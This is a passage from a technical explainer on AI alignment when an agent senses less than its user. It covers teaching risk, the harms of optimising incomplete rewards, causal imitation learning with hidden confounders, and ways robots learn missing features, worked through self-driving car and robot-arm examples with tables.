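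Suppose a passenger cares about punctuality, comfort and quiet with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the car measures only punctuality. The teaching risk is 0.75. A microphone to measure quiet would lower it to 0.67, while a comfort sensor would lower it to 0.33, so TRGREEDY picks the comfort sensor.

Haug and colleagues tested the method on grids divided into two-by-two blocks, with one feature for each block. In one set of 100 runs on a ten-by-ten grid, a few blocks had high rewards, a few were obstacles that carried penalties, and the rest hardly mattered. The agent started with five random readings. In most runs, TRGREEDY first added the feature for a high-reward block or an obstacle.

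They also ran 100 comparisons on larger grids with 100 blocks, with 70 random features to choose from each time. TRGREEDY did much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the agent's learning with every possible addition and picked the one that performed best, but that method took far longer to run and required the user to know how the agent learns. TRGREEDY needs only the user's weights and the matrix *A*, although a user who could write down all the weights would already have solved much of the problem.

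In another experiment, Haug and colleagues gave agents random sets of between 1 and 100 readings. Performance varied less when the teaching risk was low, as the theorem suggests, but many agents also did well when it was fairly high. A high risk need not be harmful, partly because the measure doesn't account for which features rise and fall together. A car that measures jerkiness but not nausea may have a high teaching risk even if jerkiness predicts nausea perfectly.

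### When the agent optimises an incomplete reward

An agent that copies demonstrations stays fairly close to them, at least in the features it can measure, but nothing keeps an agent that maximises an incomplete reward close to demonstrated behaviour. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a user who cares about *L* attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. The user always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.

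One of their examples is a website that chooses which posts to show people. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, post diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best result is a score of 5 for each, a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, the system scores about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1.

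Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles in one state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the agent could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to increase its reward. How much this harms the user depends on how low these attributes can go.

To see how utility can fall without limit, suppose a car can gain a point of punctuality, *p*, only by giving up a point of comfort, *c*. Lateness lowers the passenger's utility by 2⁻ᵖ and discomfort lowers it by 2⁻ᶜ, so each trade halves the loss from lateness and doubles the loss from discomfort. The car's reward is *p*.

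| Punctuality | Comfort | Cost of lateness | Cost of discomfort | Passenger's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 8 | 0.125 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.125 | 8 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | −1,024 |

The incomplete reward works well at first, because the car starts out too slow and the passenger benefits from arriving sooner. But the car keeps getting faster past the best balance between time and comfort, making her much less comfortable to save time she hardly values any more.

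The general theorem needs two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the states that the available resources allow and that give the user at least that much utility must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if the agent goes far enough in any direction, it will either run out of resources or bring the user's utility below that level. Second, the agent must be able to push at least one omitted attribute low enough. Under these conditions, the agent will eventually bring the user's utility below any given level.

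In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that the user ends up worse off than at the start. In Neth's example, an agent maximises happiness and ignores beauty, while the user's utility is the sum of the two. The user always ends with a utility of about 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero. A user who started with 3 of each is worse off, but one who started with 2 of each is slightly better off. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. An incomplete reward can harm a passenger even if there is a worst possible ride.

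Neth proposes two other conditions. If every best possible state has some omitted attribute above its minimum, maximising the incomplete reward can't produce the best result. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and reducing it to the minimum would always leave the user worse off than at present, the agent will eventually make things worse than doing nothing would. The second condition seems plausible for comfort, since most passengers would rather keep their present rides than have the most uncomfortable ride possible, however punctual. Both results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

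Adding the missing attributes doesn't remove the danger if the agent gives them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) considered rewards that increase with every attribute the user cares about but trade them off differently from the user. If the user would hate even one of the states where the agent can't increase one attribute without reducing another, some such reward leads the agent to that state. For example, a restaurant agent with accurate data on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could maximise such a reward by serving as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

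### Limiting the damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to make an incomplete reward safer. One is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in its reward is also a gain for the user. But this can also rule out useful changes. In the punctuality example, a car that had to keep comfort at 3 could never improve on the starting utility of −8.1, even though −2 is possible. It is also hard to make an agent preserve things that nobody has told it about.

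The other remedy is for the user to keep updating the reward. At each stage, the reward should include the attributes that would bring her the most utility for the resources spent. The passenger would reward punctuality at first and stop the car when punctuality and comfort mattered equally, at −2. This works if she intervenes often enough and the car never wastes resources. A wasteful car might destroy a lot of comfort for a tiny gain in punctuality before she could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The reward then always includes the attributes that matter most and least at that moment, and the agent keeps everything else constant.

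Neth objects that this requires the user to measure every attribute at some point, when attributes are usually left out because they are hard to measure. Neth suggests, more modestly, stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse overall. A passenger could do this without being able to say how much she values comfort, but only if she notices the harm.

A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimises. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much information about the user's preferences a reward must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. The reward has to identify a safe outcome and enough alternatives in case that one is impossible. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the information required increases at least a millionfold. Their main theorem assumes that the agent cannot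 infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information required would still be impractically large.

More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information about the user's preferences is enough for a reward that improves on the starting point, provided the agent optimises it only to the right degree. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats that distance and the amount of human feedback as separate budgets, and examines how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. The designer still has to find the right place to stop, and can't rely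 on the incomplete reward to find it, because that reward keeps rising after results for the user have started to get worse.

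## Can the agent learn by copying a user who sees more than it does?

A designer who can't write down a good reward could use *imitation learning*, in which the car learns from the way a person drives. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, the agent learns to act as the person did in situations that look the same to it. But the person may see a difference between two situations that look the same to the agent, and may have a good reason to treat them differently.

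The main example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) is teaching a car when to accelerate, using data from drones that film motorway traffic. The drones record each car's position and speed, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which human drivers also respond to.

### A perfect copy that earns half the reward

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem using variables that are each 0 or 1. Let *Z* be what the drone records, such as whether the car in front is close, and let *L* be that car's tail light. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neither helps to predict the other. The right action *X* is 1 if *Z* and *L* match and 0 if they differ. The reward is 1 for the right action and 0 otherwise. Real driving doesn't work like this, but the rule makes the light matter as much as possible.

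| *Z* (recorded) | *L* (not recorded) | Driver's action | Driver's reward | Copy's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The driver sees the light and always earns 1. But in the drone's recordings, she chooses each action half the time, whether *Z* is 0 or 1. A car that reproduces these frequencies exactly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average, however many recordings it learns from.

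In this example, no rule based on *Z* alone could earn more than 0.5, so the sensing gap accounts for the whole loss. Copying can also lose more than the gap makes unavoidable. In the earlier icy road example, the road is icy on one ride in ten, driving fast on ice loses 100 points, and driving slowly on a clear road loses 5. A driver who can see ice drives fast on 90% of rides. A car that copies the driver but can't see ice will also drive fast on 90% of rides, but it will choose those rides at random.

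| | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Driver who sees ice | 0 |
| Car without an ice sensor, always slow | −4.5 |
| Car without an ice sensor, copying the driver | −(0.1 × 0.9 × 100) − (0.9 × 0.1 × 5) = −9.45 |

A car that copies the driver does about twice as badly as a car with the same sensors and an aligned reward. The driver went fast because she knew the road was clear, but the copying car goes fast without knowing that. Teaching risk measures what the car's sensor readings miss about the reward, so it doesn't capture the loss from missing the driver's reasons.

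### The backdoor condition

A *causal diagram* shows which quantities directly influence which others, with an arrow for each influence. In the motorway example, the tail light influences both the driver's action and the outcome:

action ← tail light → outcome.

This is a *backdoor path*, a link between the action and the outcome that doesn't come from the action's own effects. Zhang and colleagues give a test for whether an agent can copy successfully despite such paths. The designer erases the arrows that leave the action, so that any remaining links between the action and the outcome are backdoor paths. The designer then looks for a set of features, all visible to the agent, whose values make the action and the outcome independent once we know them. If such a set exists, the agent should copy how often the driver chose each action for each combination of those values.

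To see why this works, compare the average results:

- driver: Σ P(*z*) × P(*x* given *z*) × E[*Y* given *z*, when the driver chose *x*]
- copy: Σ P(*z*) × P(*x* given *z*) × E[*Y* given *z*, when the copy chose *x*].

Here *Y* is the outcome, and the sums run over all values of *z* and *x*. The sums differ only in the last factor. In the tail-light example, that factor is 1 for the driver and 0.5 for the copy, because the driver's action carries information about the light and the copy's does not. When the backdoor condition holds, an action in a given situation leads to the same average outcome whoever chose it.

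Zhang and colleagues show that the condition would hold if the light affected the driver but did not directly affect the outcome. A more natural example is a driver who speeds up when a lively song comes on the radio.

| Hidden influence | Diagram | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Tail light | action ← tail light → outcome | No, because the car can't see the light |
| Song on the radio | action ← song | Yes, if the car sees everything else that influences both action and outcome |

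The car can't hear the song, but in the same traffic it can speed up as often as the driver does. Although the moments will differ, the average result will be the same because the song doesn't affect whether speeding up is safe.

Zhang and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no visible set of features passes the test, no copying rule can be guaranteed to match the driver in every world that fits the diagram. A copying rule might still match her in some of those worlds, or come close.

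The condition can also hold in some circumstances and fail in others. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider recordings of a driver that leave out the speed limit. A car that learns from them will tend towards the driver's average speed, which may be too fast for a winding road and too slow for a motorway. But in heavy traffic the driver can't go as fast as the limit allows, so the limit no longer influences her speed and the car can safely copy her. The ordinary backdoor condition needs only one quick check of the diagram, but Jamshidi and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NP-hard once it includes facts that hold only in certain circumstances, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

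### Before the action and after it

Like structural alignment, the backdoor condition requires some features to make an action and an outcome independent. But it concerns what led to the action, whereas structural alignment concerns what follows it. Once we know the features the agent can see, also knowing the driver's reasons for acting must not help us predict the outcome.

A car can therefore satisfy one without satisfying the other. A reward based on the car's full record always gives structural alignment. But the driver responded to a tail light that isn't in the record, so her actions contain information that the rest of the record does not.

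Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to copy when the backdoor condition fails, and this one relies on a surrogate much as structural alignment does. Suppose every effect of the driving on the passenger's stomach goes through jerkiness, and nothing else links the two. The car then doesn't need to reproduce the driver's choices, only how often her rides are jerky. With the figures used earlier, 75% of brisk rides and 12.5% of gentle rides are jerky. If 25% of the driver's rides are jerky, the car can match this by driving briskly on one trip in five:

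(0.2 × 75%) + (0.8 × 12.5%) = 25%.

Since 40% of jerky rides cause sickness, the driver and the car will each make the passenger sick on 10% of rides. To match the driver's rate, the car must know how its own driving affects jerkiness. In some diagrams, it can work this out from the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on a task in which each action produced an image of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the image influenced a surrogate. They measured the distance between the copy's outcomes and the expert's by adding up the differences in each outcome's probability. The distance was 0.06 for their method and 0.19 for ordinary cloning.

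### When seeing more makes the copy worse

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the car does best by using every feature it has, as designers might expect. They used a version of the motorway example in which the recordings also showed whether a car on the left was braking. The left-hand car responded to the same tail light as the driver and also to the weather, which the recordings left out and which affected the outcome too.

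A copy that used only the speed of the car in front matched the driver's outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002. Adding the left-hand car's braking raised the distance to 0.29. The driver in this model ignored the weather, but the left-hand car's braking depended on it. The copy used that braking as a clue to the tail light, which made its own speed depend on the weather.

Ordinary testing can miss this kind of fault. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to walk through mazes by copying an expert. In one task, a four-legged robot couldn't sense which way it was facing and had only a compass that the wind disturbed. If an eastward gust swings the compass to the east and also makes the expert turn right, the robot can learn to turn right whenever the compass points east. It will then walk into walls when the wind changes.

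When the wind was the same as in training, copies that used the compass did about as well as copies that ignored it, and sometimes better. The results were very different when Tagor and colleagues changed the wind, or the tremors that disturbed a similar sensor on a humanoid robot.

| Task | Expert's success rate | Best copy ignoring the misleading sensor | Best copy using every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
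| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The robots did this well even though the strict backdoor condition failed, because they could infer enough about what the expert would do from their other readings. But Tagor and colleagues knew the causal diagram because they had built the mazes. A carmaker would have to work out which sensors were misleading, and a test drive in the usual conditions wouldn't show which ones.

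### A car that cannot hear horns

An agent that lacks one of the user's senses can sometimes get the same information from its other senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives the example of a driver who looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side. A car without a microphone can still copy the driver perfectly if its cameras show everything that determines whether a horn sounds. Three events may occur, one in front, one behind and one to the side, each with probability 0.5. A horn sounds if an odd number of them occur, and the driver acts on the horn. A car with cameras all round can count the events and always earn the full reward of 1. Without side cameras, it can't tell whether the number is odd, and its expected reward falls to 0.5 whatever it does.

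Real rides involve many decisions, and a mistake in one can change what the next should be. Kumor and colleagues therefore start with the last action and work backward, replacing the driver's rule for each action with the copy's rule. Each action must either pass the backdoor test or have no effect on the outcome when the copy chooses all later actions.

Suppose a driver moves into the left lane because she heard on the radio that the right-hand exit is closed. The car didn't hear this, so it can't copy her choice of lane. But if it passes a sign about the closure while there is still time to change lanes, the earlier mistake does no harm. If we compared their actions one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that the car can't do as well as she does.

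Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing which features a copying agent should use. They drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. The table gives the average difference between the expert's results and the agent's.

| Situation | Sequential backdoor test | Visible features that the expert used | All visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible feature is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
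| The copy needs a feature that the expert didn't use directly | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| A later action can make up for an earlier mistake | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| No copy can be sure of matching the expert | reports that copying can't be guaranteed | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Even the worst of these errors is small, because hidden influences rarely matter much in a model drawn at random. The examples in which a copy loses half the reward are deliberately extreme. The test shows only whether the diagram rules out a loss, not how large the loss will be in a real car.

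### Three sets of sensors

The motorway example involves three observers: the driver, the drone and the car that will learn from the recordings. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) treats them separately. The learning car may have a good view of a light that the drone missed, in which case the problem is in the recordings, not the car.

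In their example, a car in the slower lane signals before pulling out, and the driver behind it in the fast lane slows down to let it in. A drone that misses the signal records only that cars pull out when the driver slows and stay in their lane when she doesn't. A designer could wrongly conclude that her slowing down causes the other car to pull out. A car that learned this would predict that keeping its speed up prevents anyone from pulling out, and could crash.

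Etesami and Geiger's solution is to use what engineers know about the drone's sensors to work back to what the driver saw. Suppose a signal is on half the time, and the driver brakes when it is on and never otherwise. The drone detects 80% of signals and reports a signal by mistake in 10% of the other cases. Its recordings will then look like this:

| | Drone reports a signal | Drone reports no signal |
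|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 40% | 10% |
| Driver doesn't brake | 5% | 45% |

A car that simply copied these recordings would brake for 89% of reported signals (40 out of 45) and on 18% of the other occasions (10 out of 55). But let *a* be how often the driver brakes with the signal on, and *b* how often she brakes with it off. The top row gives two equations:

- 0.8*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.40
- 0.2*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.10.

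The only solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, so the driver brakes exactly when the signal is on. A car that can see signals clearly can now copy her actual rule.

If the drone couldn't see signals at all, there would be only one equation, *a* + *b* = 0.5, with many solutions. For example, the driver might brake for every signal, or only when there is none. Etesami and Geiger's method would then return the whole range of possible rules, and the designer would need other knowledge to choose between them.

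Etesami and Geiger's driving simulation was of this harder kind. The driver saw the other car's speed, between 40 and 60 km/h, and its indicator. The observer received only a noisy measurement of the driver's own speed. To recover a single rule, they specified part of the rule themselves by constraining how the driver's car could respond to the indicator. One requirement was that it shouldn't speed up when the indicator was on.

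They also tested a related method on drone recordings of German motorways, using pairs of cars less than 50 metres apart and travelling at 80 km/h or more. They tried to predict how the car behind would be accelerating 1.5 seconds after the lead car's action, from readings they had deliberately scrambled and made noisy. Working back through the known distortion gave better predictions than a simpler averaging method, but only with enough data, because its estimates varied too much when there were few recordings.

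### Asking the expert to see less

If copying fails because the expert sees more than the agent, the designer can restrict what the expert sees. In the ice example, a driver who couldn't see ice would sensibly drive slowly all the time. A car that copied her would score −4.5 instead of −9.45.

Researchers often train self-driving cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, by having them copy an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of everything directly from the simulator. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden from the car's cameras, or pull out through a narrow gap because it has the other cars' exact speeds. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) made the expert ignore road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view. They also made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

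The scores below reflect how much of each route the car completed, with penalties for collisions and other violations. There were 36 routes, each about two kilometres long.

| | Original expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own score | 73 | 73 |
| Score of the car that copied it | 22.5 | 34.1 |

The two experts drove equally well, but copying the restricted one produced a much better driver. On shorter routes of about 150 metres, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. After further changes, including more training data, extra sensors and clearer route directions, the best copy reached 62 on the long routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to small errors that build up until the car is in a situation the expert never demonstrated.

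Their expert was a program with hand-written rules, which made it easy to restrict. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) restricted human experts instead, and for a different reason. Their robot had to push pegs into holes of matching shapes. People demonstrated the task by remote control, using images from cameras on the robot's arm. In some demonstrations, the researchers hid the shape of the hole or added noise to the images. The robot always learned from the full, clear images. It trained on square and star-shaped pegs and then tried two new shapes.

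| What the person saw | Successful demonstrations | Robot's success, plus-shaped peg | Robot's success, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole hidden | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A person who can see the hole goes straight to it, so the robot learns movements that suit that shape. If the person has to feel around for the right position instead, the robot learns a way of searching that also works for other shapes. But the restriction can go too far, as it did with the heavy noise, because the person still has to be able to do the task.

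The same thing happened in a maze game. Players who could see only their immediate surroundings averaged 51.6 steps to reach the goal, compared with 28.6 for players who saw the whole maze. Copies of both groups did about equally well on the mazes used in training, but copies of the restricted players did better on new ones. Giving the other copies twice as many demonstrations didn't remove the difference. Zisselman and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the copy's error. Part of that limit grows with √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting *I* to a quarter would halve that part, and so would demonstrating four times as many tasks.

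A designer could also skip the expert and let the agent learn from a reward using its own sensors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) uses simulated walking tasks to compare this with copying a better-informed expert. Copying takes less computation, but which method works better depends on how random the hidden part of the world is. An expert trained for exactly the same conditions was not always the best one to copy, and adding noise to an expert's movements during its training sometimes made it a better teacher.

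### What history, questions and rewards can recover

A car that can't sense something now may be able to infer it from what happened earlier. If traffic has been moving at 30 for several minutes, the speed limit is probably low. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also uses history this way, but separates what the expert knows from noise that nobody sees. In its example, an airline's experts set prices based on what they know about seasonal demand, and changes in operating costs, which they don't know about at the time, push prices up or down. An agent copying the experts should try to infer the demand and ignore the effect of the cost changes.

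The noise affects both the recent history and the recorded action, so an agent copying the expert can easily mistake the noise for part of the expert's policy. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise at one moment is independent of the noise *k* steps earlier. They then look for a policy whose actions match the recorded ones on average, given the history up to *k* steps ago. Current noise can't have influenced history that old, so it averages out.

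In the airline simulation, ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, even when it used the full history. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as *k* grew from 1 to 20. Demand changed about every 30 steps, so information from 20 steps ago was of little use. Shao and colleagues also proved that over *T* steps the copy's loss is at most

*T*² × (learning error + 2*δ*),

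where the learning error is adjusted for how hard the noise is to remove, and *δ* limits how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. Even a copy that learns perfectly may therefore lose something if *δ* is above zero.

The agent can also ask the expert what to do. In a method called DAgger, the agent acts for itself and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Shao and colleagues note that many applications have no expert on hand to ask, but that this method can help when the expert has hidden information. For example, a car trained on recordings of a driver may learn to keep doing 70 whenever it is already doing 70, because the driver only went that fast where the limit allowed it. If the car then reaches 70 in a town, it treats its own speed as evidence that the limit is high. A driver can correct this mistake by telling it to slow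 down to 30. But the car still can't see the speed limit, so once she stops answering, it has to rely on other clues such as houses and street lamps.

Some knowledge of the reward can let the agent do better than it would by copying, because it no longer has to aim for the same results as the driver. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations, and the agent then maximises it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for both this method and cloning assume that the expert and the agent observe the same things. A designer with some independent knowledge of the reward depends less on that assumption. In the example of jerky rides, matching the driver meant making passengers sick on 10% of trips. If the designer knows that jerkiness is bad and that nothing else matters, the car can drive gently every time and cut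 that to 5%. But in the tail-light example, the car can't earn more than 0.5 without seeing the light, even with exact knowledge of the reward.

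## How can an agent learn the features its user cares about?

The car that let its passenger out in a bicycle lane had the images it needed and lacked only the relevant concept. Most research on teaching agents missing concepts uses robot arms. In a standard task, the robot carries a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The person wants the mug kept upright and away from their laptop, but the robot may represent only the length of its path.

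### Measuring how well two representations match

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues set out four requirements for a robot's representation:

- It should include everything that matters for the person's goal.
- It should leave out everything else, because a robot can learn accidental patterns from irrelevant details.
- The robot should be able to learn it without taking much of the person's time.
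- The person should be able to understand it.

Their measure of alignment puts these into a formula:

alignment = −(error of the best linear map) − λ × (size of the robot's representation).

A linear map estimates each of the person's features by multiplying the robot's numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The error is the sum of the squared differences between these estimates and the person's actual features, over all situations. The size is how many numbers the robot uses, and the designer chooses λ, the penalty for each one. Bobu and colleagues allow only linear maps because the robot might need many more labelled examples from the person to learn a more complicated one. The formula has no term for the fourth requirement, which they think follows almost automatically because a robot that can estimate the person's features can show the person its estimates.

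Suppose the person cares about the mug's distance from the laptop, and we check five positions: 20 cm and 10 cm to the left, directly above, and 10 cm and 20 cm to the right. If the robot records these as −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, no single weight works on both sides of the laptop. The best weight is zero, which gives an error of 20² + 10² + 0² + 10² + 20² = 1,000. With λ = 50, the scores are as follows.

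| Robot's representation | Error | Size penalty | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position left or right of the laptop | 1,000 | 50 | −1,050 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Distance from the laptop and from a fork | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The position contains all the information about distance, but it scores worst because the robot would still have to work out the concept.

The measure treats all the person's features as equally important, whereas teaching risk accounts for how much the user cares about each one. It also requires the person's own representation, which nobody can write down in full, so in practice researchers use features they chose themselves.

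Bobu and colleagues conclude from a review of more than 100 papers that a more structured representation gives better alignment but always takes more human effort. A robot may need thousands of demonstrations to learn to carry mugs from raw camera images. A list of features greatly reduces that number, but someone has to think of each relevant feature, such as the mug's distance from a laptop. In one comparison, using features that a person taught one at a time led to a third of the alignment error of using raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

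### Noticing that a concept is missing

Suppose the robot has features for tilt and height but not for laptops. It carries the mug over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm sideways. If the push also happens to raise the arm a little, the robot may infer that the person wants the mug higher.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot first check whether any feature it knew could explain a person's push. They assumed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). If one of two options has one point more reward, a person chooses it 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 99% when β = 5. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimated it from the push. If the push doesn't improve anything the robot can represent, the person seems to be acting at random, and the estimate of β is close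 to zero. The robot therefore treats a low estimate as a sign that it lacks a feature.

The robot then asks for *feature traces*. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable, then repeats this in other directions. The feature's value should fall steadily along each trace, so every pair of positions gives the robot a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give more than 7,000. The robot trains a small neural network on them, adds the result to its list of features, and goes back to the original push to work out how much the new feature matters.

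The researchers compared learning from feature traces with learning the whole reward from full demonstrations, in three tasks that each had one unknown feature. They checked the learned rewards at 10,000 positions of the arm. Feature traces gave the more accurate reward however many traces or demonstrations they used, even though the demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 positions.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than an expert's, but the rewards built on them were better than those learned from an expert's full demonstrations. All 12 had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore didn't test whether someone who pushes the arm on impulse can identify what bothered them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends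 the method so that a person can teach each feature separately before the robot learns any reward.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help a car learn how fast its passenger likes to take curves. In the earlier example, a passenger said "Slow down!" because of the bends, and the car inferred that she wanted more distance from the vehicle ahead. If she also said it on empty roads, a car using this method could detect that distance didn't explain her corrections. She could then teach it about bends with a series of clips, from fast, tight bends to slow, gentle ones. Comfort in general would be harder to teach, since people may not know how to demonstrate something so abstract.

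A robot may be unable to explain a correction even when it already has the relevant feature. For example, it may have learned to avoid a laptop that someone has since moved. The method in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shifts the corrected path back to where the object used to be and checks whether a known feature would have explained the correction there. If so, the robot updates that feature for the object's new position.

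Feature traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that none of the methods they tested could learn from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. They instead had the robot repeat the same motion while the person moved the objects. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup in place, only the laptop can explain the change. One of their models then learned roughly the right feature, but the 2020 method couldn't do so even with these edits.

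Their approach can also express preferences about the objects themselves, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop, which nobody can show by moving the arm. Similarly, a car's passenger could delete a lorry she has no way of moving from a replay of her ride. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the experiments don't show how well other people would make them.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

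A robot may have the right feature without having learned how much it matters to the user. Suppose a person demonstrates the mug task three times and concentrates on keeping the mug upright. The mug passes the laptop at 10, 35 and 60 cm. Either the person doesn't care how close the mug gets to the laptop, or they were too busy to think about it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why more demonstrations of the same kind can't settle this. In their model, a feature affects the demonstrations only through the product of its importance and the attention the person pays to it. An importance of 5 with no attention gives 5 × 0 = 0, and so does an importance of 0 with full attention. The robot therefore has to ask:

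1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature and some of whom ignore it.
3. It works out which features the person most likely neglected and names them, for example by saying that it is unsure about distance to the laptop.
4. The person gives more demonstrations with those features in mind.
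5. The robot learns from both sets of demonstrations, relying on each mainly for the features that the person was attending to at the time.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, these questions generally worked better than asking about features at random. They helped less when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features often did well on height too.

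Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people and a real robot arm. The table shows the average change in reward after three more demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst path and the best.

| What happened before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The participant watched the robot's current attempt | −0.016 |
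| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The gain was small and depended on the special weighting in the method's last step. Without it, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. The robot seems to gain mainly from knowing what the person was paying attention to, and less from any improvement in the demonstrations.

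Naming the feature changed what people tried to show. After watching the robot's attempt, they often misidentified the feature that needed work. But they didn't find the explanations significantly less tiring or clearly prefer them. Five people liked the explanations best, five liked watching the robot, and two liked having no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so we don't know how much harm naming the wrong one would do.

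### Editing the features in words

Saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies the missing feature much more directly than pushing the robot's arm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to edit the robot's features in response to such comments. It can add distance from the laptop, generalise this to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. GPT-4o also writes the code that calculates each new feature. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much the features matter.

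The researchers compared this system with three others on a simple navigation task. A score of 1 means the best possible path, and 0 means the worst.

| Method | Needs an addition | Needs a generalisation | Needs a removal | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kinds of edit | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Additions only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removals from an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
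| One request to rewrite the whole list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A simulated arm also received five corrections, with different objects on the table each time. The system with three kinds of edit learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

In one study, 12 people typed their own corrections and rated the full system above the additions-only system for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. However, the researchers had told them which preference to teach. The system also uses corrections only to identify which features matter. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the request to give distance more weight.

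### When the user has the wrong picture of the agent

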